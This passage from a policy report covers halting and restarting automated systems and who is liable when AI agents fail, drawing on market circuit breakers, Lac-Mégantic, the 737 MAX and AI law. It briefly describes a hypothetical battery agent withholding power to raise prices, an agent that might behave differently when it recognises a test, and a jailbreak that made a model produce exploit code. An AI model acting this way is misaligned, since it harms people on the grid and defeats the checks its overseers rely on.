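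Other evidence favors halts. The 2018 study of Chinese price limits found the opposite of a magnet effect, as trading in individual stocks tended to calm down when prices neared the daily limit. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four market-wide halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, has questioned whether the market needed such frequent pauses during a major fundamental shock.

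*Critical Market Crashes* also lists a practical argument for trading halts: they give brokers time to contact clients, get new instructions and collect more collateral. It notes, however, that some of the countries with the strictest circuit breakers, including France and Switzerland, had some of the largest losses in the 1987 crash. This is weak evidence against breakers, since those countries differed from others in many other ways.

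Designers may be able to keep trading halts while reducing the rush to sell before them. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, triggering a halt by volatility instead of a price level weakened the magnet effect. The choice of trigger could matter more as AI agents take up trading, because an agent that learns from past halts may discover that selling just before one is profitable.

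### The train at Lac-Mégantic

Stopping a physical system can be justified and still cause a disaster. On the night of 5 July 2013, an engineer working alone parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope in Quebec, seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The lead locomotive was smoking badly, but the engineer and a traffic controller agreed to deal with it in the morning.

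A train has hand brakes, which press mechanically on the wheels and need no power. The locomotives also have air brakes, which gradually lose their grip unless an engine keeps the air pressure up. Railway rules required the hand brakes to hold the train on their own. The engineer set seven of them, but the train needed at least 17 and possibly 26, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*. The engineer tested them with the locomotives' air brakes still on, so the train didn't move and the test appeared to succeed. The engineer then left the lead locomotive running and went to a hotel.

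The locomotive caught fire shortly before midnight. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The railway sent a track maintenance employee with no background in operating locomotives to meet them. The firefighters and the employee discussed the train with a traffic controller and left, and nobody started another engine.

Air then leaked from the brakes. A sudden loss of pressure would have applied the automatic brakes on every car, but this leak, at about 1 pound per square inch per minute, was too slow to trigger them. Just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the center of town, where the oil exploded and killed 47 people.

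The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* found that the firefighters had to shut the engine down because its oil was feeding the fire. But the engine was also helping to hold the train. When the train started to move, the hand brakes were supplying only about a third of its braking force. The firefighters could have put out the fire safely if someone had started another locomotive or set more hand brakes.

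The danger continued after the crash. The locomotives had broken away and stopped on a rising slope beyond the town. About an hour and a half later, during the evacuation, some rolled back toward downtown, and railway staff did not secure them until about 3:30. Canada's transport department later ordered railways not to leave locomotives unattended on a main track while attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

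### Shutting down in the right order

A sequenced shutdown brings a system to a safe state through steps in a fixed order. Chemical plants often have valves that move to their safe position when power fails, so a power cut starts the shutdown. On the parked train, by contrast, a loss of power slowly released the brakes holding it.

For the battery, which is still delivering 24 megawatts at 18:03, a sequence might look like this:

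1. Transfer the battery from the agent to its ordinary control system, which holds the output at 24 megawatts.
2. Withdraw the agent's bids and cancel its passwords.
3. Save the logs and a copy of the agent.
4. Ask the grid operator to bring up a replacement plant.
5. Reduce the battery's output as the replacement arrives.

The operator would deepen the shortage by starting with step 5. The people on duty also need the sequence in writing beforehand, because they can't design it during an emergency. Perez found no AI law that sets an order for shutting a system down.

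One American bill recognized that shutting down an AI model could hurt people who depend on it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to have the ability, before training began, to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and any modified versions under their control, according to the bill summary in Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*, a page about the state senator who wrote the bill. Developers would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and to describe in advance when they would order one.

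The infrastructure clause addressed a real problem, but it gave the decision to a company that may not know what its customers use the model for. If one model runs a hundred batteries and a million chatbots, shutting it down for the chatbots might do little harm, while shutting it down for the batteries could cause a blackout. A developer that can't tell them apart has to choose between risking a blackout and leaving everything running. To weigh the disruption, it would need to know which customers run infrastructure and whether they have a backup.

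### Returning the 737 MAX to service

Restarting a system raises the same questions of authority and evidence as stopping it, and the answers from aviation are unusually detailed. In both Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. After the first crash, in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency left the planes in service while Boeing worked on new software.

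The second crash came on 10 March 2019. China grounded the plane on 11 March, Europe on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March, before anyone had established the cause. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, since a plane in flight cannot safely stop at once.

The FAA's order had no end date. The agency lifted it in November 2020, with a directive listing the work airlines had to complete on each plane before flying it again. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and pilots needed new training. The FAA also inspected each newly built MAX itself, a task it had previously left largely to Boeing. European regulators made their own decision two months later. None of them waited for the Ethiopian investigators' report on the second crash, which was finished in December 2022. Regulators needed evidence that Boeing had removed the danger, and they could get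 it without a complete history of the accident.

This approval covered the faults the regulators had examined. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, for reasons unrelated to MCAS, and the FAA grounded 171 planes until airlines had inspected them.

Restarting without knowing the cause is riskier. In 2017 the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant unexpectedly shut it down. Investigators found that malware designed to reprogram those controllers had accidentally triggered the shutdown. According to press reports, the plant had shut down in a similar way two months earlier, and its staff had restarted it without finding the malware, although that seemingly needless shutdown was their only warning.

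A company can sometimes repair a system without stopping it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars by sending them a software update that added warnings and restrictions to its Autosteer feature, and the cars stayed on the road. Four months later the federal safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because crashes had continued.

The incentives that distort stopping also distort restarting. The battery's operator loses money every hour the agent is off and would bear only part of the cost of another failure, so it may restart too early. A regulator that would be blamed for another failure may wait too long.

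A fixed test can limit both. Suppose the operator and the regulator agree that the agent may return if its chance of failing on any evening is below 2 percent. They could run it through simulated evenings and require 149 in a row without a failure. An agent that failed on 2 percent of evenings would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing, because 0.98^149 is about 0.05. The simulated evenings would have to resemble real ones, and the test would be less reliable if the agent could recognize it and behave differently.

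### Reopening a market

When a US stock exchange reopens a stock after a pause, it holds an auction and doesn't ask anyone to certify a repair. Traders submit orders during the pause, and the exchange looks for the price at which the most shares can change hands. Suppose these are the orders for the stock that fell from $40 to $38:

| Price | Shares buyers want at this price | Shares sellers offer at this price | Shares that can trade |
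|---|---|---|---|
| $38.00 | 60,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| $38.50 | 30,000 | 35,000 | 30,000 |
| $39.00 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 10,000 |

The exchange would reopen the stock at $38.50. The auction shows that buyers and sellers are willing to trade in quantity, but it can't show whether the algorithm that caused the fall is still faulty. The firm that runs the algorithm has to check that separately.

A poor restart procedure can cause another halt. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in fewer than 500 stocks and funds. They paused some repeatedly because prices often jumped again soon after reopening. The exchanges later changed the procedure. If a reopening auction would produce a price outside set limits, the exchange now extends the original five-minute pause by another five minutes and widens the limits, repeating this until the price falls within them.

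### Restoring Fable 5

The most prominent restart of an AI model so far came after the export-control directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. A jailbreak found by Amazon researchers had prompted the directive. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. It tested weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that all of them could produce the same code.

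Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, an ongoing inconvenience for users. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.

Access then returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for a set of American organizations. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, while access to Mythos 5 for other partners was still under discussion. Restoring access to a small group first limits the damage if a repair fails, but here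 the first users got the more powerful version, presumably because the government trusted them.

Anthropic wanted the restart and made the repair, but government researchers tested it and a government official made the decision. The 737 MAX returned to service in a similar way, but the FAA published the list of required repairs, while the Commerce Department had not published even its original directive. Outsiders can't tell whether the government allowed the restart because of the new classifier, or whether it would have accepted Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do the same. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

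Perez found no law that establishes who may authorize an AI system's return to service or what evidence they need. Perez proposes that every emergency order name the conditions for resuming and the person who may certify that they have been met. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. Such a scale could make arguments about severity more precise, but Anthropic's outline does not set a score at which a government should halt a model or allow it to return.

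## Who answers for the harm: developer, operator, manager or regulator?

Suppose the battery agent returns to service, holds back power again and this time causes a blackout. A resident falls on a dark staircase, a factory loses a batch of steel, and the electricity regulator wants to know whom to fine. Compensating people and blaming someone are separate tasks. An insurer can pay the resident even if nobody did anything wrong, but a fine or a prison sentence seems fair only if whoever receives it was at fault. Fault can be hard to establish when an agent has worked out its own strategy.

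### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People have traditionally held a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. A machine that learns keeps changing after it leaves the factory. Matthias argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict its behavior, even in principle, so blaming them for it is unfair. Society can give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

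*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the problem further, into four gaps that paying the resident's medical bills would not close. After the blackout, there may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody at the energy company who can explain what the agent did, and no official who can give the public a proper account of it. The fourth gap arises before any harm occurs, when engineers and managers don't see preventing it as their job.

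One reply is that Matthias should have looked at the decision to use the agent. The energy company chose to let an unpredictable agent run a large battery, even though nobody chose to hold back power on the night of the blackout. The company can accept responsibility for the results as a condition of using the agent. The law already treats some owners this way. In England, for example, a tiger's keeper has to pay for almost any injury the tiger causes, however careful the keeper was.

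This settles who pays, but not who deserves blame. An energy company that tested its agent for months and followed expert advice has done nothing shameful by using it. The reply also depends on the company having known the risks, which it may not have if the developer kept quiet about the model's weaknesses.

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, proved a mathematical version of the gap. They require a fair division of responsibility to meet four conditions:

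1. Nobody is responsible without having contributed to the outcome.
2. Nobody's share exceeds what they could have foreseen.
3. At least one party has a significant share.
4. The shares add up to the whole.

In their model, no division can meet all four once people and AI agents influence one another in a loop and the agents are autonomous enough. In a simplified version, autonomy runs from 0 to 1, and each party can foresee at most 1 minus the agents' autonomy. If four parties are in the loop and autonomy is 0.8, each can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.8, so at least a fifth belongs to nobody. With *n* parties, the problem begins when autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.75 for four.

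The theorem depends mostly on its second condition. A law that makes an animal's keeper pay for a bite nobody could have foreseen drops that condition, so it can assign the whole cost. Courts can also hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that nobody can divide among them, and Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this as a precedent. Their theorem is therefore a better argument against searching for a single culprit than against making somebody pay.

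### Many hands and moral crumple zones

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when people made every decision. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson didn't think this excused them, and would judge each official by what that person did, knew and was free to do, rather than blame whoever was in charge or everyone equally.

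*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. An agent's action may result from a user's request, a company's standing instructions, the model's own output, sensor data and messages from other agents, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. The companies blaming one another for the Iberian blackout had the same difficulty, though no AI was involved.

When so many people are involved, blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where operators cut back the emergency cooling water. They thought a relief valve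 had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but this showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

Responsibility for the 2018 Uber crash is less clear-cut. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. The driver had been streaming a television show on a phone and bore some of the blame. But Uber had disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. These decisions, which managers and engineers had made months earlier, made the driver's inattention more dangerous.

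*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) describes a similar pattern in public agencies, where someone reviews an AI system's output at the end, after other people have chosen its objectives and data. The same could happen to the battery's engineer, who stopped the agent a minute too late because the company required a manager's permission.

Lawmakers can prevent some of this by moving liability away from the nearest person. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is not criminally liable for the way the car drives itself. The manufacturer or software developer is liable instead, according to interface, a think tank.

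### Liable for risks it can't see

Regulators usually place duties on the firm that carries out an activity, such as a bank or an energy company. Reed and colleagues argue that this works only if the firm knows about the risks and can control them. A bank that employs a human trader can ask what the trader is doing, give new instructions and explain a mistake afterward.

A bank that buys a trading agent may be unable to do any of this. One company trained the model, another adapted it for trading, and both may treat what they know as confidential. Either may have created a risk without realizing it. The bank could demand information in its contracts, but it would have to know what to ask for. If the agent breaks a rule, the regulator fines the bank, because the bank is the firm it supervises. The company that could have removed the risk loses nothing, even though the bank couldn't see the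 risk.

A firm that monitors its agent closely can even end up worse off than one that monitors very little, because monitoring creates evidence of what the firm knew, while the less careful firm can plead ignorance more convincingly. Several regulators may use the same evidence. If a bank's monitoring for the FCA reveals bias, for example, the bank may also have to answer for breaches of data protection law and the AI Act.

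Some rules require a result, regardless of what the responsible party knew. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes an organization that decides how to use people's data responsible for using it lawfully. The Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The tax authority argued that no official had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this defense because the tax authority had chosen to use the system and act on its output. Philosophers have given essentially the same reply to Matthias.

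Reed and colleagues consider such rules less strict in practice than on paper. Regulators publish guidance, and a firm that followed it may only have to put things right for the future. Regulators also tell firms to set up risk management systems, but no such system prevents every failure, so a heavy penalty for a single failure is hard to justify. The resulting standard falls between reasonable care and a guarantee. An operator is still responsible if it blames the agent, but it may avoid a serious penalty by showing that it prepared well.

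Their main proposal is to keep primary responsibility with the operator while extending some duties to its suppliers. Regulators could do this through contracts. The FCA already requires firms that outsource work to make sure the supplier discloses anything likely to affect the service, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to its data and premises. AI companies may resist such terms because they can't predict what an agent will do either. The regulator could also supervise the most important suppliers directly. The people overseeing an agent could have live access to its logs and perhaps the authority to suspend it.

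Where the law requires reasonable care, they suggest that an agent should do at least as well as a human would. Britain has a similar standard for self-driving cars, which must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The comparison is harder to make for an agent that changes a hundred bids a second, because no human has done that job.

Reed and colleagues also suggest that the major AI providers could be required to analyze system-wide risks, since regulators may lack the expertise. The providers would then be judging their own products, the same weakness Perez found in the AI Act's rule on suspending a system. Microsoft funded the research, although most of the proposals would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft.

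### A named manager

British financial regulators address the problem of many hands by requiring firms to assign responsibility in advance. The Senior Managers Regime began in 2016, after very few senior bankers had faced penalties for the financial crisis. Under it, named people approved by the regulators are responsible for key areas of a firm's business. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalize the manager personally, but it must show that the manager failed to take "reasonable steps" to prevent the breach.

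The regime has already been applied to a failure that involved a supplier. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform built by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023. Among other criticisms, it said the officer had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepts an AI developer's word that an agent is safe could be in a similar position, though it is less clear what that manager should have checked.

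*The Mills Review* (Sheldon Mills, 2026), a report for the FCA on AI in retail finance, examined how well the regime would work as AI does more on its own.

| What the AI does | What the person does | How well the regime works |
|---|---|---|
| Serves as a tool | Carries out the task | Well |
| Plans and acts with a person | Shares the work | Well |
| Recommends an action | Decides | Well, if the person really questions the advice |
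| Prepares an action | Authorizes it | Oversight becomes more difficult |
| Acts within set limits | Monitors the results | Control becomes hard to prove |

In the last row, the manager is still accountable but may be unable to show that anyone had meaningful control. Mills did not recommend replacing the regime, and no firm that responded to the review asked for that. The firms wanted to know what counts as reasonable steps when an agent acts alone, and Mills recommended that the FCA clarify this. The FCA was not planning a separate AI rulebook, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), but it was expected to publish a guide to good and poor practice later in the year.

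A manager can't check every trade an agent makes, but can set its limits, decide how staff test it and choose who may stop it without asking permission. Mills also sees personal liability as a protection in a race to adopt AI, because a firm might otherwise treat fines as a cost of doing business. Much depends on how the regulator interprets "reasonable steps". If it decides in hindsight that any step the manager omitted would have been reasonable, the manager becomes a moral crumple zone. The regime also applies only to financial firms, so AI developers and power plant operators generally don't have to name a responsible manager.

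### Suppliers that everyone uses

A named manager at one bank can do little about a model that fifty banks share. Under the UK's critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators then oversee those services directly. The supplier must assess itself every year, test how it would cope in severe scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected the first designations of major AI providers by the end of the year.

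The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, created a similar system. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors published their first list of 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors' recommendations to these suppliers are not binding, but as a last resort national authorities can make financial firms suspend or end their use of a supplier's services. Authorities could in effect stop an AI model across much of the financial system, though doing so could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

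Both regimes were designed mainly for outages and cyberattacks. A model could run without interruption, pass its resilience tests and still lead a hundred trading agents to sell at the same time. Mills recommends that the FCA consider asking for broader powers over critical suppliers, because its current powers cover only systemic problems. Reed and colleagues warn that foreign governments may object to British supervision of their companies, and that an AI provider could receive contradictory instructions from several countries.

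### When the operator becomes the developer

The EU's AI Act can move duties from a large AI company to its customer. Under Article 25, this happens when the customer rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The customer could change the purpose without altering any code.

Suppose an energy company buys a general-purpose agent intended for office work and has it decide which neighborhoods to disconnect during a shortage. This use makes the agent a safety component in the electricity supply, so the company counts as its developer. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company will have to manage the agent's risks, document how it works, provide a stop function, and correct or withdraw it if it doesn't comply. The company can disconnect the agent from its own equipment, but it can't retrain the model,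 which runs on another company's servers. It also can't warn other customers whose agents have the same fault, because it doesn't know who they are.

The rule makes sense because only the energy company knew about the new purpose, and no AI developer can test its model for every possible use. To help the new developer get the information it needs, the Act also requires companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Some free and open-source components are exempt.

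An original developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't have to help the new developer. A cautious AI company can put such a ban in its standard terms, so a customer that ignores it takes on all the duties with the least help. This is fair to the AI company, but it doesn't make the agent any safer for the neighborhoods it controls.

### Compensation for the victims

Companies can decide in their contracts who pays if an agent fails. A model developer may try to exclude liability for what a customer does with its model and make the customer responsible for testing, as Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains. The resident on the staircase has no contract with the developer or the customer and must rely on the general law.

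In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. This statement on how English law applies to AI harms covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It is not binding, but courts have cited the group's earlier statements.

The resident would probably have to prove negligence, meaning that someone owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused foreseeable harm. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or operator is "highly likely" to be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless that kind of act was unforeseeable. This partly answers Matthias, because a developer or operator could be liable without having predicted that the agent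 would hold back 36 megawatts at 18:00, if they should have foreseen that it might hold back power.

Whittaker (2026), a lawyer who belonged to the taskforce's expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a general-purpose model is less exposed to liability than a company that builds an agent for one task. Whittaker also explains that replacing a person with an agent can leave victims worse off. An employer has to pay for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer was careful. This rule doesn't cover AI systems because they are not legal persons, so the victim has to show that a human or a company was at fault.

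Failing to intervene can also reduce what a company recovers. If the battery's owner sued the developer for its own losses, a court could lower the damages because the owner's staff ignored the first errors, but the developer would still have to pay part of the claim.

Under English negligence law, someone who causes a blackout may not have to pay for all the losses that follow. In *Spartan Steel* (1973), contractors cut a cable and left a metal factory without power for over 14 hours. The Court of Appeal made them pay for the metal spoiled in the furnace and the lost profit on it, but not for the lost profit on four more batches the factory could have melted if the power had stayed on.

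The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, makes some claims easier. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If the manufacturer defies an order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect, which helps victims when the developer holds an agent's logs.

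The directive protects individuals rather than businesses, and it does not cover purely financial losses.

| Loss | English negligence law | New EU product liability rules |
|---|---|---|
| The resident's injury | Covered if someone was careless | Covered if a defect caused it |
| The factory's spoiled batch | Covered if someone was careless | Not covered |
| The factory's lost production | Usually not covered | Not covered |
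| An investor's losses in a crash | Usually not covered without a contract | Not covered |

Businesses in the EU still have to rely on contracts and national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the UK, strict product liability probably doesn't apply to pure software, though Whittaker notes that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review this.

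A right to compensation is worth little if the company responsible can't pay. Repsol alone is claiming €120 million over the Iberian blackout, far more than the owner of a single battery could pay. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the possibility that people will go on relying on an AI system after its owner has gone. Compulsory insurance, like that for cars, would help with the first problem. But insurers are used to car accidents, which happen mostly independently, whereas a flaw in a shared model could produce hundreds of large claims at once.

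### Do regulators pay for their mistakes?

People harmed by a regulator's failure to act rarely recover damages from it. The SEC received several warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud but did not stop it, and some victims sued. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2013 because American law protects agencies from damages for decisions that involve discretion. Britain's FCA is also immune from damages, unless it acted in bad faith or violated someone's human rights.

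Grid operators can have similar protection. Millions of Texans lost power during a winter storm in February 2021, and more than 200 people died. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT, the nonprofit company that runs most of the Texas grid, has the same immunity from lawsuits as a government agency.

Governments sometimes pay without being legally liable. London Capital & Finance, a British firm that sold high-risk bonds to the public, collapsed in 2019, and an independent review found that the FCA had not supervised it effectively. The government then compensated many investors.

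Claims over needless or unfair interventions are also difficult. British law protects exchanges from most damages claims over their regulatory decisions, so Elliott and Jane Street had to sue for damages over the cancelled nickel trades under human rights law, and they lost. Courts are more willing to overturn an intervention than to award damages for it. A judge blocked the first ban on deepwater drilling, for example. Overturning an order helps if it is still in force, but it doesn't recover the profit lost during an evening when an agent was switched off.

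Immunity has a reasonable purpose. If regulators were liable for every failure to act, they would stop systems at the slightest doubt, and if they were also liable for every needless stop, they might never act. Protecting them from both kinds of claim removes the financial pressure but leaves the political pressure, which is uneven because a blackout usually leads to a public inquiry, while few people hear about an unnecessary stop.

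Regulators may soon depend on AI for their own decisions. Mills recommends that the FCA use AI to monitor firms continuously and look for trouble spreading between them, while human supervisors still decide when to intervene. An official who saw no warning from the AI and let a crash unfold would be in much the same position as a bank manager whose AI agent had gone wrong. The manager would have to show the FCA that they had taken reasonable steps, but no outside regulator could fine the official for failing to do the same.

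## How can the public and other outsiders report, contest or take part?

A resident whose lights flicker at 18:02 may notice the battery's failure before anyone at the energy company does. One of the developer's engineers may have worried about the agent for months. Neither can stop the agent, so what they know helps only if it reaches someone who can. There are four main ways to get it to that person.

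| Route | Who may use it | Who receives the information | Must the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Developers, and in California and New York also the public | A government office | Within seven days in the EU, but not in California or New York |
| Whistleblowing | Employees, and in the EU also contractors | A manager or a public authority | EU authorities must follow up and reply, but California's need not |
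| Complaint under the AI Act | Anyone | A national authority or the EU's AI Office | It must take the complaint into account |
| A say in setting the limits | Often anyone | A regulator, exchange or standards body | It usually has to consider comments but may reject them |

### Incident reports

The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incidents happened. This requirement will probably matter for infrastructure only once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. The deadlines in the European Commission's *Article 73* start when the developer or operator becomes aware of the incident.

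| Law | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 days | 10 days after a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

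Suppose the battery agent counts as high-risk and causes a blackout on a Monday. If the disruption is serious and irreversible, the developer must report it by Wednesday, and the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the power is back the next morning, the developer might argue that the disruption was reversible and that the deadline for reporting it is 15 days. The developer may submit an incomplete report at first. It must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the agent in any way that could obscure the cause.

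The operator will often know about an incident first. The AI Act requires it to tell the developer before it tells the authority, but Perez would have it tell both at the same time.

The AI Act's two-day deadline was written partly for infrastructure but may rarely apply to it. Under the Act, developers with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws have to report only violations of fundamental rights. The Commission's draft guidance cites critical infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, as an example, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours, but only for events that compromise computer systems or their data. An agent that withholds electricity to raise the price may not compromise either, so an energy company that built its own agent might not have to report the episode under either law. The Commission invited comments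 on such overlaps in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

The American laws apply to developers of the most advanced models. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through certain routes, such as weapons or a model's escape from control. If an agent manipulated electricity prices, the incident would probably not qualify, even if it cost households millions.

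Members of the public can report incidents too, according to the legislative digest of *SB 53* and, for New York, the insurance publisher IRMI. But a resident whose lights flicker, for example, would first have to find out that an AI model was involved.

A report may not lead to any action. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which LawAI says has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. New York's go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can write rules for developers, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Perez notes that neither law specifies what the recipient should do with a report or ensures that it has the expertise to respond.

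Outsiders can't check whether the recipient responded, because none of these laws requires anyone to publish the reports. In California, the public can't obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The office will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing trade secrets. It must also send the legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Vietnam's new national portal will publish penalties against AI companies, but not the incident reports.

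### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects any employee of an advanced AI developer who reports a violation of the law to the authorities, including a failure to report an incident. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic risk even when nobody has broken a law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to the company's directors every quarter.

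LawAI finds several gaps in SB 53's whistleblower protections. Contractors have no protection, although AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behavior. An employee who expects an accident to kill 49 people has weaker protection than one who expects it to kill 51. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, while other violations of SB 53 can cost $1 million. An employee who loses a job can also sue, which probably deters companies more than the fine.

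All these protections are for the developer's staff, so an engineer at the energy company would have to rely on general employment law. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act violations and extends to contractors.

Financial regulators also pay for information. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The CFTC has a similar program, which is also open to outsiders. An anonymous trader studying market data from the day of the Flash Crash noticed large sell orders that kept moving away from the market price, and reported them to the CFTC. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who had traded from a house in London. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. Economists dispute how much these orders contributed to the crash,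 but the regulators' own report on it had not mentioned them.

The trader could do this work because futures exchanges sell detailed records of orders. Australia's grid operator publishes generators' bids the next day, so outsiders can do similar work on batteries. But bids alone would not show them why an agent held back 36 megawatts.

### Complaints and explanations

*Article 85*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the AI Act complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the Act sets no deadline for a decision. EU data protection law is stricter, because a person can go to court if the data protection authority gives no update on their complaint within three months.

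The EU's AI Office has opened complaint routes for the systems it supervises, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. National authorities handle complaints about other systems, including those that run infrastructure.

A complaint must allege a violation of the Act, which is hard without knowing how the system made its decision. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them, but the European Commission's *Article 86* excludes the infrastructure systems in point 2 of Annex III.

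Two other provisions make similar exceptions. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess how a high-risk system might affect fundamental rights before they use it, unless it runs critical infrastructure. *Article 49* requires most high-risk systems in Annex III to be registered in an EU database, but critical infrastructure systems go in national registers, which it does not require countries to make public.

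Suppose an AI system chooses which neighborhoods lose power during a shortage, and a resident with a dialysis machine at home wants to know why their neighborhood is always among the first. The resident can't demand an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, although someone refused a bank loan on an AI system's advice could. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, points out that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The GDPR probably wouldn't help the resident either, since a utility can disconnect a whole neighborhood without using anyone's personal data.

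### The case for secrecy

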